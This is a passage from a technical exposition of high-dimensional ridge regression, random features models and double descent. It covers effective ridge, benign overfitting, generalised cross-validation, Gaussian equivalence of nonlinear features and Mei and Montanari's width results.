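| Inputs | Location of the signal | Bias | Variance | Excess error at λ = 0 | Best λ | Excess error at best λ |
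|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any | 2.500 | 1.000 | 3.500 | 0.40 | 3.11 |
| Two eigenvalues | High-variance half | 0.625 | 2.125 | 2.750 | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| Two eigenvalues | Low-variance half | 10.000 | 2.125 | 12.125 | about 60 | 4.98 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 5. When the signal lies in the low-variance half of the inputs, the interpolator does far worse than that, even without noise. Fitting such a signal requires large coefficients, so the minimum-norm solution instead fits part of it with unrelated high-variance inputs, which add error on new data. The best ridge penalty in this case is so large that the predictions are close to zero.

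Correlated inputs can also add a peak. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.001. The variance per unit of noise, V, diverges at φ = 1, falls to 4.9 at φ = 1.5, rises to 15.8 at φ = 2, and falls again to 2.0 at φ = 3. At φ = 2, the number of high-variance directions equals n, so the fit passes a second interpolation threshold for those directions alone. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, also found that the ridgeless error can rise and fall several times above φ = 1. Two groups of directions with very different variances are therefore enough to produce a second peak, even without a neural network.

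### When no penalty is best

Since the interpolator already has an effective ridge, it is natural to ask whether an explicit penalty still helps. For a signal with no preferred direction, it always does as long as there is noise. Suppose the coordinates of β are independent Gaussians with variance r²/d and the noise is Gaussian too. The expected value of β given the data is then exactly the ridge fit with

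λ = σ²φ/r²

No other predictor has a lower average error, whatever C is. This λ is zero only if σ² is zero.

The argument fails when the signal favours the high-variance directions, because the effective ridge can then be larger than the ideal one. In the two-eigenvalue example with the signal in the high-variance half, the best λ is positive for σ² above 0.12, zero at 0.12 and negative below. A negative λ cancels part of the effective ridge. It is safe as long as |λ| is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n, although the fit no longer matches the labels exactly. Without noise, the best λ is about −0.09, which lowers κ from 1 to 0.66 and the error from 0.625 to 0.534.

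Wu and Xu proved the general rule behind this. Raising λ always lowers the variance. If the squared coefficients tend to be larger in directions with larger eigenvalues, raising λ from zero also raises the bias, so the best λ is negative when the noise is small enough. If they tend to be smaller in those directions, a positive λ helps even without noise. The best λ is never negative when φ < 1. Their simulations with 300 samples and 600 features match the limiting formula.

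Kobak and colleagues had already seen the effect in real data. They predicted ten blood-chemistry measurements of 64 rats from the activity of genes in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validated error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and close to the lowest for four others. The sample is small, but Kobak and colleagues report the same pattern in several other genomic data sets.

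They reproduced it in a simulation with 64 samples and an SNR of 10, in which all features are weakly correlated with one another and have equal coefficients, so that β lies exactly along the leading eigenvector. From about 600 features upwards, the best penalty was negative, and at 1,000 features it was −150, or −2.3 after dividing by n. The general-covariance formula gives a minimum at the same penalty, which is good agreement for a limit evaluated at n = 64. According to the formula, moving from a penalty of zero to the best penalty lowers the effective ridge from about 14.8 to 12.3, but the excess error only from 0.257 to 0.243. A penalty of zero is therefore already close to the best, which is the more useful finding for practice.

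Negative penalties can also make the error diverge. On MNIST digits with 2,000 random features and 64 training images, Kobak and colleagues found the lowest error at a penalty near −80, but only after excluding 20 of the 100 training sets. The error diverged in those 20 because the penalty came too close to cancelling the smallest eigenvalue.

Perfect alignment is rare in real data, but it arises naturally in a model from Hastie and colleagues. They suppose that a small number k of hidden variables determines the label, and that each of the d observed features is a noisy linear measurement of those variables. The covariance of the features then has k eigenvalues equal to 1 + d/k and all others equal to 1, and β lies in the span of the k leading eigenvectors. Adding a feature gives another measurement of the same k variables, which helps average out the measurement noise, whereas in the isotropic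 case it added an unknown to the problem.

The ridgeless error in this model falls steadily beyond φ = 1 and is lowest as φ goes to infinity. For large φ, the best non-negative penalty is λ = 0, even with noisy labels. The measurement noise in the features adds roughly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, as Kobak's random columns do, so the fit needs no further regularisation. Of the linear models considered so far, this one behaves most like large neural networks, whose error keeps falling as they grow.

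### Benign overfitting

In all of these examples, the excess error stays above zero however large n is. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm fit to noisy labels can instead come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor. Their answer uses two effective ranks of the covariance after removing its k largest eigenvalues:

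r_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ)² / Σ_{j>k} sⱼ²

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if the eigenvalues in those directions are all the same, and both are smaller if a few of these eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes that r_0 is the usual "effective rank" in statistics.

The effective ridge explains why these quantities matter. Suppose r_k is much larger than n. The directions after the first k then contribute nearly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, and κ is close to their total variance divided by n. If the first k eigenvalues are far above this κ, then

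u ≈ k/n + n/R_k

The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n samples. The term n/R_k is the error from using the tail to fit the noise. It is small when the tail has many more than n directions, because each new input then overlaps only slightly with the directions used to fit the noise. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows, both terms vanish and κ becomes negligible compared with the eigenvalues of the signal directions.

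For example, if n = 1,000, ten directions have variance 1 and carry all the signal, and a million other directions have variance 0.00001, then κ is about 0.01 and u is about 0.011. With a signal variance of 5 and σ² = 1, the excess error is only about 0.011, even though the fit matches every noisy label exactly.

With noisy labels, the excess error can't vanish in the proportional limit. At λ = 0, the fractions sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) add up to n, so their average is 1/φ. The average of their squares is at least 1/φ², which makes u at least 1/φ and the variance at least σ²/(φ − 1). Isotropic inputs attain this bound, so they have the lowest variance of any covariance at the same φ. The excess error can therefore vanish only if d/n grows without limit. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, calls overfitting "tempered" when it settles at a fixed excess error, as it does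 in the proportional limit away from the peak.

Having more directions than samples is also not enough for benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues found that it is possible for a much narrower range of covariances when the inputs are infinite-dimensional than when their dimension is finite but grows faster than n. In infinite dimensions, the eigenvalues must have a finite sum but decay slowly enough to leave a large effective rank in the tail, and even power-law decay is too fast.

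Han and Xu point out that the effective-rank bounds hold only up to unspecified constants, whereas the equation for κ is exact to leading order. But the bounds identify the covariances for which the error vanishes, without requiring d/n to be fixed.

### Estimating test error from the training data

All of these formulas require C, β and σ², which are unknown in practice. The leave-one-out argument gives a way around this. Let β̂₋ᵢ be the ridge fit without sample i. The formula that relates R to R₋ᵢ also relates the two errors at xᵢ:

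yᵢ − ⟨β̂₋ᵢ, xᵢ⟩ = (1 + δᵢ)(yᵢ − ⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩), where δᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n

On the left is the error on a point that the fit has not seen, and on the right is a multiple of the training error at the same point. Since every δᵢ is close to δ, averaging the squares gives

test error ≈ (κ/λ)² × training error

The factor can be computed from the inputs alone. Let S = XRXᵀ/n be the matrix that turns the labels into fitted values. Its diagonal entries are δᵢ/(1 + δᵢ), so λ/κ is approximately 1 − Tr S/n. The resulting estimate is generalised cross-validation (GCV):

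GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − Tr S/n)²

Atanasov and colleagues found this relation in every model they studied. In each model, the S-transform, which is κ/λ here, measures the gap between training and test error.

In the isotropic example with φ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the training error at λ = 0.01 is only about 0.00043. The factor κ/λ is about 102, and its square turns this into a test error of 4.46, noise included. As λ goes to 0, the numerator and denominator of GCV both vanish, but their ratio has the limit

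n yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y / (Tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹)²

The training data can therefore still be used to estimate the test error when the training error is exactly zero. The derivation assumes that the samples are independent and that test points come from the same distribution, so the estimate does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

Hastie and colleagues proved that, for isotropic inputs, choosing λ by GCV or leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same limiting prediction error as the best λ. Han and Xu showed that, for most signals, the λ selected by GCV also nearly minimises the error in the coefficients and yields the shortest confidence intervals of their type.

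A well-chosen penalty also removes the peak. For isotropic inputs, the excess error at the best λ is r²κ/(1 + κ), which stays finite at φ = 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, going from 553 to 900 samples nearly tripled the ridgeless error. With the best λ, the same increase lowers the error from 2.94 to 2.00. At 1,000 samples, where the ridgeless error diverges, the tuned error is 1.79. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved for certain isotropic models that the optimally tuned error never rises as the sample or the model grows. They also found experimentally that tuning the penalty can reduce double descent in neural networks. Wu and Xu extended the result for sample size to any covariance with bounded eigenvalues, provided β has no preferred direction.

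The effect of increasing model size still depends on what the added features contain. In the omitted-feature model of Hastie and colleagues, with a = 2, the error of tuned ridge regression is lowest near φ = 1, where the ridgeless error is highest.

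## Why nonlinear features act like linear features plus noise

The predictors so far have all been linear in the inputs. The random features model passes each input x through hidden units σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d), whose outputs depend on one another in complicated ways because they share the same x. In the proportional limit, we can replace each output with a linear function of x plus independent Gaussian noise without changing the test error. This replacement, called Gaussian equivalence, lets us analyze the nonlinear model with resolvent methods.

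### Splitting up the activation

Suppose every input has squared length d, which is nearly true of Gaussian inputs. Over the random draw of w, the number z = ⟨w, x⟩/√d then has a standard Gaussian distribution. Suppose also that σ(z) has mean zero (if it doesn't, we subtract its mean). We can write such an activation as a sum

σ(z) = c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + c₃h₃(z) + …

of Hermite polynomials: h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. For a standard Gaussian z, each of these has mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones has mean zero. The coefficient cₖ is the mean of σ(z)hₖ(z).

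The mean square of σ(z), which we call η, is therefore the sum of all the cₖ². The linear term contributes ζ = c₁². Integration by parts shows that c₁, the mean of zσ(z), equals the mean of σ′(z), so ζ is also the square of the activation's average slope. The remainder, η − ζ, measures how nonlinear the activation is.

Hermite polynomials also behave simply for two inputs at once. If z and z′ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, then hₖ(z)hₖ(z′) has mean ρᵏ, and products of different degrees still have mean zero. Applying the same random w to inputs x and x′ gives a correlation of ρ = ⟨x, x′⟩/d. At infinite width, the kernel of the random features model is therefore

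K(x, x′) = ζρ + c₂²ρ² + c₃²ρ³ + …

An input has ρ = 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries of K(X, X) equal η. Two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, with ρ of order 1/√d. For d = 1,000, ρ is typically about 0.03, ρ² about 0.001 and ρ³ about 0.00003.

Small entries can still matter, because there are n² of them. In the linear term they do: the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d stay of order 1, reaching 4 when n = d. The entries ρ² consist of an average, 1/d, and fluctuations around it. The average produces a single eigenvalue of about n/d, in the direction of the all-ones vector. The fluctuations have eigenvalues of at most about 2√(2n)/d, which is 0.09 for n = d = 1,000 and vanishes in the limit. From the third power on, even the sum of all the squared off-diagonal entries vanishes. Apart from that one direction, the higher powers survive only on the diagonal:

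K(X, X) ≈ ζXXᵀ/d + (η − ζ)I

The quadratic functions of x form a space of about d²/2 dimensions. If n is only of order d, the quadratic parts of the n inputs are almost exactly perpendicular in that space, so the quadratic part of one input carries no information about any other input and acts like noise.

The same argument works with inputs and weight vectors exchanged. If we fix the weights and average over inputs, the nonlinear parts of two different hidden units are almost uncorrelated, and each has variance η − ζ. This suggests replacing the whole N × n matrix of features as follows:

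σ(WXᵀ/√d) → √(ζ/d) WXᵀ + √(η − ζ) Θ

The rows of W are the weight vectors, and Θ has independent standard Gaussian entries. The true nonlinear part is a fixed function of W and X, and it matches Θ only in means and correlations.

The table gives the constants for four activations, including η′, the mean square of σ′(z), which only the first-layer part of the NTK needs.

| Activation | ζ | η | η′ | Nonlinear share (η − ζ)/η |
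|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| tanh | 0.367 | 0.394 | 0.464 | 7% |
| Centred ReLU | 0.250 | 0.341 | 0.500 | 27% |
| Centred absolute value | 0 | 0.363 | 1 | 100% |

The centred ReLU is max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), and its η is 1/2 − 1/(2π). The nonlinear part contributes 0.091 to η, and 0.080 of that comes from the quadratic term.

### Only the linear part of the target is learnable

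The same replacement applies to the labels. Adlam and Pennington generate theirs with a very wide two-layer network with random weights, the teacher, and add noise of variance σ². If the teacher's activation has constants ζ_T and η_T, the labels are equivalent to a linear function of x with variance ζ_T, plus independent noise. The noise includes the nonlinear part of the teacher, so

SNR = ζ_T / (η_T − ζ_T + σ²)

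Even with σ² = 0, the SNR is only 2.75 for a centred ReLU teacher and 13.4 for a tanh teacher. It is zero for a centred absolute-value teacher, so in this regime a random features model can do no better on that teacher's labels than on pure noise, even though the labels are a deterministic function of the inputs.

For d = 1,000, a general quadratic function has about 500,000 coefficients. If the minimum-norm fit recovers the same share of the signal as in isotropic regression, then with 2,000 samples it recovers about 0.4% of a quadratic signal with no preferred direction. Learning the quadratic part of the target takes on the order of d² samples.

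### The ridge hidden in a nonlinear kernel

The extra (η − ζ)I in the infinite-width kernel has the same form as a ridge penalty. A new input has a small ρ with every training input, so only the linear term matters in K(x, X), which is close to ζxᵀXᵀ/d. Substituting both approximations into the kernel regression formula gives

f̂(x) ≈ xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + (d/ζ)(η − ζ + λ)I)⁻¹y

This is ridge regression on the raw inputs. Its penalty divided by n is φ(η − ζ + λ)/ζ, which is positive at λ = 0 unless the activation is linear. The ridgeless kernel predictor therefore fits every training label exactly but predicts new labels as ridge regression would. It can do both because the nonlinear part of the kernel changes the prediction at a training input while hardly affecting predictions anywhere else.

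The effect is large at φ = 1, where the error of ridgeless linear regression peaks. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, a ridgeless kernel built from the centred ReLU has an excess error of 1.88 at this point, and one built from tanh has 2.06. Optimally tuned ridge regression has 1.79, so the ReLU kernel comes close to it without tuning.

We can also work out when an explicit penalty would still help. The best penalty on the raw inputs, σ²φ/r², equals φ/SNR, so the best penalty for the kernel is

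λ = ζ/SNR − (η − ζ)

Adlam, Levinson and Pennington derived this condition in *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions* (2019), but their printed version reverses the sign of η − ζ, which contradicts their own discussion of the condition. In the example, where the SNR is 5, the best λ is about −0.04 for the ReLU kernel, whose nonlinearity regularises slightly too much, and about 0.05 for the tanh kernel.

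If the teacher and the model have the same activation and the labels contain no added noise, SNR equals ζ/(η − ζ) and the best λ is exactly zero. In Bayesian terms, this is because an infinitely wide random teacher is a Gaussian process whose covariance is the model's own kernel, and the interpolator is the expected value of the teacher's output given the training data.

At finite width, the noise Θ contributes a random matrix ΘᵀΘ/N in place of the identity, so the nonlinearity is a less reliable substitute for a penalty. Adlam and colleagues studied this for φ = 1/2, noise of variance 2 and a ridge penalty that was too small. With 50 hidden units per sample, the right activation made up for almost all of the missing penalty. With four per sample, the best single activation gave an error of 0.945, compared with 0.581 for a linear activation with a well-chosen penalty. Giving different hidden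 units different activations lowered the error to 0.783.

### From kernel matrices to test error

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved the approximation for K(X, X) when the kernel has the form f(⟨x, x′⟩/d) and f is smooth enough near zero and near the typical value of ‖x‖²/d. The inputs may be correlated, as long as x = C^(1/2)z, where the covariance C has bounded eigenvalues and the coordinates of z are independent with slightly more than four finite moments. The largest eigenvalue of the difference between the kernel matrix and its approximation, which includes the all-ones term, then goes to zero, so every individual eigenvalue converges. El Karoui found it surprising that the problem "becomes essentially linear", since people use kernels because they are nonlinear.

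This theorem covers a fixed kernel, which corresponds to infinite width. Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, treated widths proportional to n. They used the average traces of powers of the feature matrix to derive a quartic equation that determines its eigenvalue distribution and depends on the activation only through η and ζ. They also simulated ridge regression with a different random activation in each run, fixing only the ratio of η to ζ, and the training errors matched the predicted curves. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, analysed the same kind of matrix for non-random inputs, assuming only that the data matrix has bounded norm and that the activation doesn't change too steeply.

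Adlam and Pennington credit the linear-plus-noise model to two works from 2019: a note by Péché on the eigenvalue distribution that Pennington and Worah had found, and a paper by Adlam, Levinson and Pennington. Adlam and colleagues assume only that the inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, with errors of order slightly above 1/√d. They first calculate the correlations among the features, then show that a Gaussian matrix with the same correlations has the same limiting spectrum, and finally solve the Gaussian model. The predicted spectra also agreed well with those from CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, after the mean was subtracted. This is encouraging because the pixels in such images are far from independent Gaussian variables, but the comparison tests only the eigenvalues.

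Two feature matrices can have the same singular values but give different test errors. Pennington and Worah found that when ζ = 0 and N = d, the features have the same limiting singular values as the raw inputs. But these features have no linear part, so regression on them learns nothing about a linear target, which linear regression on the raw inputs can learn. The test error of ridge regression also depends on how the eigenvectors of the feature matrix line up with the inputs. The equivalent model must therefore reproduce traces that involve both the features and X, and Adlam and colleagues include one such trace in their theorem.

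Mei and Montanari proved that, for any fixed λ > 0, the test error converges to an explicit formula in which the activation appears only through constants equivalent to ζ and η. Their inputs and weight vectors are uniform on a sphere, and the target is a linear function, optionally with a nonlinear part that they model as a random Gaussian function with no preferred direction. They also showed that a model with Gaussian features has the same limiting error.

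Ridge regression has a closed-form solution, which makes such a calculation possible. Other losses, such as the logistic loss used in classification, have no such solution, and their training and test errors are not simple functions of the feature matrix's singular values and vectors. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved equivalence for a broad class of smooth convex losses by replacing the true features with Gaussian ones, one training sample at a time. The coefficients fitted to the other samples are independent of the sample being replaced, whose features enter mainly through their sum weighted by those coefficients. This sum has many small terms, so it is nearly Gaussian for the true features as well. Each replacement therefore changes the expected training error by only about N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors, so all n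 replacements change it by about N^(−1/2), which vanishes in the limit.

The theorem assumes that the inputs and weights are Gaussian and that the labels depend on a single direction of the input. It also requires an odd activation, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. The restriction to odd activations seems to come from the method of proof, since Hu and Lu found close agreement for ReLU in simulations with only d = 200 and n = 600.

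Neither proof of the test error covers the minimum-norm interpolator at finite width. Hu and Lu assume a strongly convex penalty, and Mei and Montanari assume a fixed λ > 0. We can let λ go to zero in the limiting formula, but Mei and Montanari only conjecture that this gives the error of the actual ridgeless fit. Their simulations with λ = 10⁻⁸ match the formula very well, so the gap is probably only technical. The infinite-width kernel with a nonlinear activation avoids this difficulty because the term (η − ζ)I keeps its eigenvalues away from zero.

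Gaussian equivalence preserves the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues and the limiting training and test errors. It may not preserve a few isolated eigenvalues, such as the one from the all-ones direction. Individual features also need not have a Gaussian distribution. A ReLU output, for example, takes its minimum value half the time.

### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation relied on inputs that are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular. El Karoui pointed out that the standard models of random matrix theory produce data with this geometry, and that real data may not have it. If the lengths vary, for instance because each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale, the nonlinearity adds a different amount to the diagonal for each input, so no single ridge penalty can reproduce its effect.

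A kernel can still act nonlinearly in high dimensions when the data have low-dimensional structure. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) models each input as a signal plus high-dimensional noise. The noise changes the inner products between different inputs very little, so the kernel matrix stays close to one computed from the signals alone, apart from a correction on the diagonal. If the signals vary along only a few directions, their normalised inner products don't shrink as d grows, so the higher powers of ρ remain.

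Clusters have the same effect. In one example, the data form four equally large clusters centred at ±√(d/2)·a and ±√(d/2)·b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, and the points scatter around these centres with a total variance of d/2. Points in the two a clusters have label +1, and those in the two b clusters have label −1. Changing the sign of x leaves the label distribution unchanged, so no linear function of x predicts the labels, and a linear-plus-noise model would have an error of at least 1.

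The ReLU kernel does far better. Two points have ρ close to 1/2 or −1/2 if their labels match, and close to 0 if they differ. The quadratic term of the kernel is therefore about 0.080 × 1/4 = 0.02 for pairs with the same label and nearly zero for other pairs. This gives the label vector an eigenvalue of about 0.01n. With 10,000 samples, that is about 100, far above the hidden ridge of 0.09, so the kernel learns these labels almost perfectly. Whether equivalence fails depends on the labels as well as the inputs. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that equivalence holds for Gaussian clusters when the labels are random.

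Wen and colleagues' own counterexample has Gaussian inputs but more data. When n and N both grow like d², the quadratic part of the features also keeps its structure, so a Gaussian model has to reproduce its correlations. They compared two targets for which this model gives identical predictions. One depends on a single direction of x, and the other is a random polynomial that spreads the same quadratic and cubic variance over all directions. With d = 50 and 1,250 samples, the Gaussian predictions were correct for the random polynomial in every case. For the single-direction target, they were correct only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared errors. They failed when the model was trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, or when the test counted misclassified points.

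The Gaussian model's predictions fail in this counterexample because the fitted predictor contains a multiple of the square of one Gaussian variable. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model reproduces, whereas other losses also depend on the shape of the distribution. Adding a small number of non-Gaussian components to the model corrects the predictions. The counterexample doesn't affect the formulas for minimum-norm regression, where both fitting and testing use squared error.

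Training the first layer causes a different problem, because the weights then depend on the data. Suppose training adds a multiple of √d·u to each weight vector, where u is a unit vector in a direction that matters for the labels. Every hidden unit then responds noticeably to ⟨u, x⟩, so the units are strongly correlated and their nonlinear parts no longer average out like independent noise. Together they can represent a nonlinear function of ⟨u, x⟩, which fixed random features can't learn from so few samples. The constants ζ and η are computed for random weights, so they no longer determine the error. A Gaussian model may still work if it uses the means and covariances of the trained features. Wen and colleagues cite numerical studies in which such models accurately predicted the errors of trained networks.

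## Random features: varying width with the data fixed

In the random features model, unlike in linear regression, the number of hidden units N can change while the data stay the same. Mei and Montanari derived the limiting test error of ridge regression in this model. To their knowledge, this model was the first natural, solvable one in which the lowest error requires a very large width, even though the learner sees every relevant input.

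### Mei and Montanari's theorem

The inputs and the hidden weight vectors are independent and uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The activation and its derivative may grow at most exponentially, which allows all the common choices. Up to a constant, the labels are

yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + g(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where g is a random nonlinear function with no preferred direction and variance F², and the noise εᵢ has variance σ² and a finite fourth moment. One example of g is a quadratic form in x with independent Gaussian coefficients, minus its mean. For every fixed λ > 0, as n, d and N grow in proportion,

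excess test error → r²B + (σ² + F²)V + F²

where r² = ‖β‖². F² appears twice because the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise in both the training labels and the test labels. If the target is purely linear, r²B and σ²V are the squared bias and the variance, with the average taken over the label noise alone.

B and V depend only on N/d, n/d, λ and the activation constants ζ and η. Each is a ratio of two polynomials in a single number, which comes from two coupled equations, one for the samples and one for the hidden units. Exchanging n and N swaps the two equations. Linear regression needed only one equation, for the trace m of the resolvent. The expected absolute difference between the actual error and the limit goes to zero.

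Since the eigenvalues of the feature matrix don't determine the test error, Mei and Montanari express the error through derivatives of the log-determinant of a larger block matrix. They find the traces of this matrix's resolvent by a leave-one-out argument, then integrate to get the log-determinant. At about the same time, Hastie and colleagues computed the variance in the ridgeless limit, which is enough to show a divergence at N = n but not what happens to the signal.

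A simulation with d = 100, n = 300 and a ReLU activation supports treating g as noise. Mei and Montanari compared three targets: x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, and the noiseless functions x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, whose nonlinear parts also have variance 0.5. The test errors were very close at every width. The last two targets are not random functions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

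### The ridgeless error on both sides of N = n

Adlam and Pennington give a closed form for the limit λ → 0. Let ω be the larger of φ = d/n and ψ = d/N, and let

χ = √((ζ + ωη)² − 4ωζ²)

a = 1 − (ζ + ωη − χ)/(2ζω)

Their printed formula for χ has 4ωη in place of ωη. Only ωη agrees with their own result for infinite width and, as the activation becomes linear, with the isotropic regression formulas. With this correction, and for a linear target, their expression rearranges to

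excess error = ar² + (ar² + σ²) N/(n − N) for N < n

excess error = E∞ + (ar² + σ²) n/(N − n) for N > n

E∞ = r²[a − (η − ζ)(ζ + φη − χ)/(2ζχ)] + σ²(ζ + φη − χ)/(2χ)

E∞ is the error of the ridgeless kernel predictor at infinite width. Below the threshold a depends on d/N, and above it on d/n.

When N < n, the fit is ordinary least squares on N features. Even with unlimited data it would have an error of ar², because N random features can't represent every linear function of the input exactly. During training, the part they can't represent acts as additional label noise. The test error is therefore given by the omitted-feature formula from linear regression, with N/n in place of φ. Here the omission follows from the limited width, so it needs no extra assumption, and it shrinks as N grows.

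*Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) describes this effect as a penalty. On average over the random weights, the model behaves like the infinite-width kernel with a ridge larger than λ. As λ goes to zero, this larger ridge also goes to zero if N > n, but if N < n it approaches the positive value at which the kernel effectively learns N directions.

Above the threshold, we can derive the extra term directly from the equivalent Gaussian model. Fix the training inputs and a new input x. The outputs of each hidden unit at these n + 1 points then form an independent Gaussian vector whose covariance is the infinite-width kernel. We can write a unit's output at x as its best linear prediction from its outputs at the training inputs, plus an independent remainder of some variance δ. The linear part reproduces the infinite-width predictor exactly. The remainder adds an error with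 mean zero and mean square

δ yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y / (N − n − 1)

The denominator comes from the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix, as in the isotropic case. Since δ yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y/n tends to ar² + σ², the limit of this expression is the second term of the formula.

The table shows the results for a centred ReLU with n = 3d, r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last column uses the best penalty λ ≥ 0, computed from Adlam and Pennington's equations for positive λ.

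| N/n | Bias | Variance | Excess error at λ = 0 | Excess error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 4.10 | 2.51 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| ∞ | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

As N grows from zero, the ridgeless error falls from 5 to about 3.85 near N = 0.36n, diverges at N = n and then falls towards 0.46. Least squares on the raw inputs has an error of 0.50. Random features offer little advantage here because the target is linear, and even at N = 10n they do worse than the raw inputs. The model is more useful for studying the effect of width than as a method for this task.

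### What a larger width does

In the table, both the bias and the variance diverge at N = n, so the peak remains even when the labels contain no noise. In isotropic linear regression, only the variance diverges. Mei and Montanari simulated the noiseless case with a ReLU activation, a linear target, n = 3d and λ = 10⁻⁸. They averaged 20 runs per point for several values of d, and the errors closely followed the predicted curve, including the peak. They consider the noiseless case important because practitioners regard many machine learning tasks as nearly noiseless.

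They also proved that bias and variance both fall strictly as N increases beyond n. In the rearranged formula, N appears above the threshold only in the factor n/(N − n), which decreases as N grows. In linear regression the bias rose beyond the threshold because every new coefficient was another unknown to estimate, but here the unknown β has d coordinates however wide the network is.

In the cases Mei and Montanari plotted, the lowest error for a given penalty was always at very large width, but this doesn't always hold for ridgeless fits. With a ReLU and n = 3d, the formula gives an infinitely wide network a larger error than predicting zero whenever the SNR is below about 0.33, and the best width is then close to zero. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, extended the theorem to n and N that grow as arbitrary powers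 of d, and found that a model with far fewer features than samples can do best when the penalty is too small and noise contributes heavily to the error.

When a large width does help, a finite number of hidden units per sample gives most of the benefit. In the example, a network with ten hidden units per sample has an error 0.19 above the infinite-width limit, and one with 100 per sample is only 0.017 above it. Hu and colleagues also conclude, in a more general setting, that a large constant ratio N/n is enough to approach the kernel's error and that growing N faster than n brings no further gain.

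Tuning the penalty removes the peak. In the last column of the table, the error falls steadily with width, from 2.51 at N = n/2 to 1.67 at N = n and 1.14 at N = 2n. Mei and Montanari observe the same pattern in their limiting curves for n = 10d, at SNRs of 5 and 1/5. Hu and colleagues also report it, for n and N of order d².

Mei and Montanari prove that, for a very wide network, λ → 0 is the best non-negative penalty when the SNR is above a critical value. (The inequalities in their formal statement are reversed, but their discussion has them right.) Their expression for the critical value involves n/d but simplifies to ζ/(η − ζ), which doesn't depend on the sample size. It is about 2.75 for ReLU and 13.4 for tanh. The best penalty for an infinite-width kernel, ζ/SNR − (η − ζ), is negative above the same SNR.

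This threshold does not apply at finite width. The SNR in the table is 5, well above 2.75, yet a positive penalty still lowers the error at N = 2n and slightly at N = 10n. The penalty stops helping once the network is wide enough for the nonlinearity to supply all the regularisation.

### Does the order of the limits matter?

The ridgeless formula comes from taking n to infinity at a fixed λ > 0 and then taking λ to zero, whereas a minimum-norm fit has λ = 0 at every finite n. Mei and Montanari conjecture that both orders of limits give the same error.

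Whether we can exchange the limits λ → 0 and n → ∞ depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, a penalty λ changes the solution by a relative amount λ/(s + λ). If every nonzero eigenvalue stays above some constant c > 0 as n grows, this change is at most λ/c for all n, and we can exchange the limits. But if even one nonzero eigenvalue shrinks to zero, any fixed λ eventually becomes much larger than that eigenvalue, while the minimum-norm fit still divides by it.

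There is good reason to expect the exchange to work away from N = n. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2024), in *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, relate the eigenvalues of the finite-width kernel matrix to those at infinite width. The relation is the same as that between a sample covariance and the true covariance, with n/N as the ratio of dimension to sample size. At infinite width, the nonlinearity keeps the eigenvalues above about η − ζ. For N > n, the limiting eigenvalue distribution therefore has no mass below

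(η − ζ)(1 − √(n/N))²

For a ReLU network with N = 2n, this bound is about 0.008, so a penalty of 10⁻⁸ should make almost no difference. At N = n the bound is zero, so the argument fails there. Even for N > n, a few eigenvalues could lie near zero without affecting the limiting distribution, so a proof of the conjecture has to exclude them.

Later results solve parts of the problem. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) proves the ridgeless case for linear regression with more coefficients than samples. The proof compares the ridgeless fit with one at a small positive λ, which is delicate because the error bound for positive λ diverges as λ goes to zero. For kernel ridge regression, which corresponds to infinite width, *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives error bounds at finite n that allow λ to shrink as n grows. The relative error in these bounds is of order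 ν⁷/√n up to logarithms, where ν depends on λ and n, so λ can shrink only if ν grows slowly enough.

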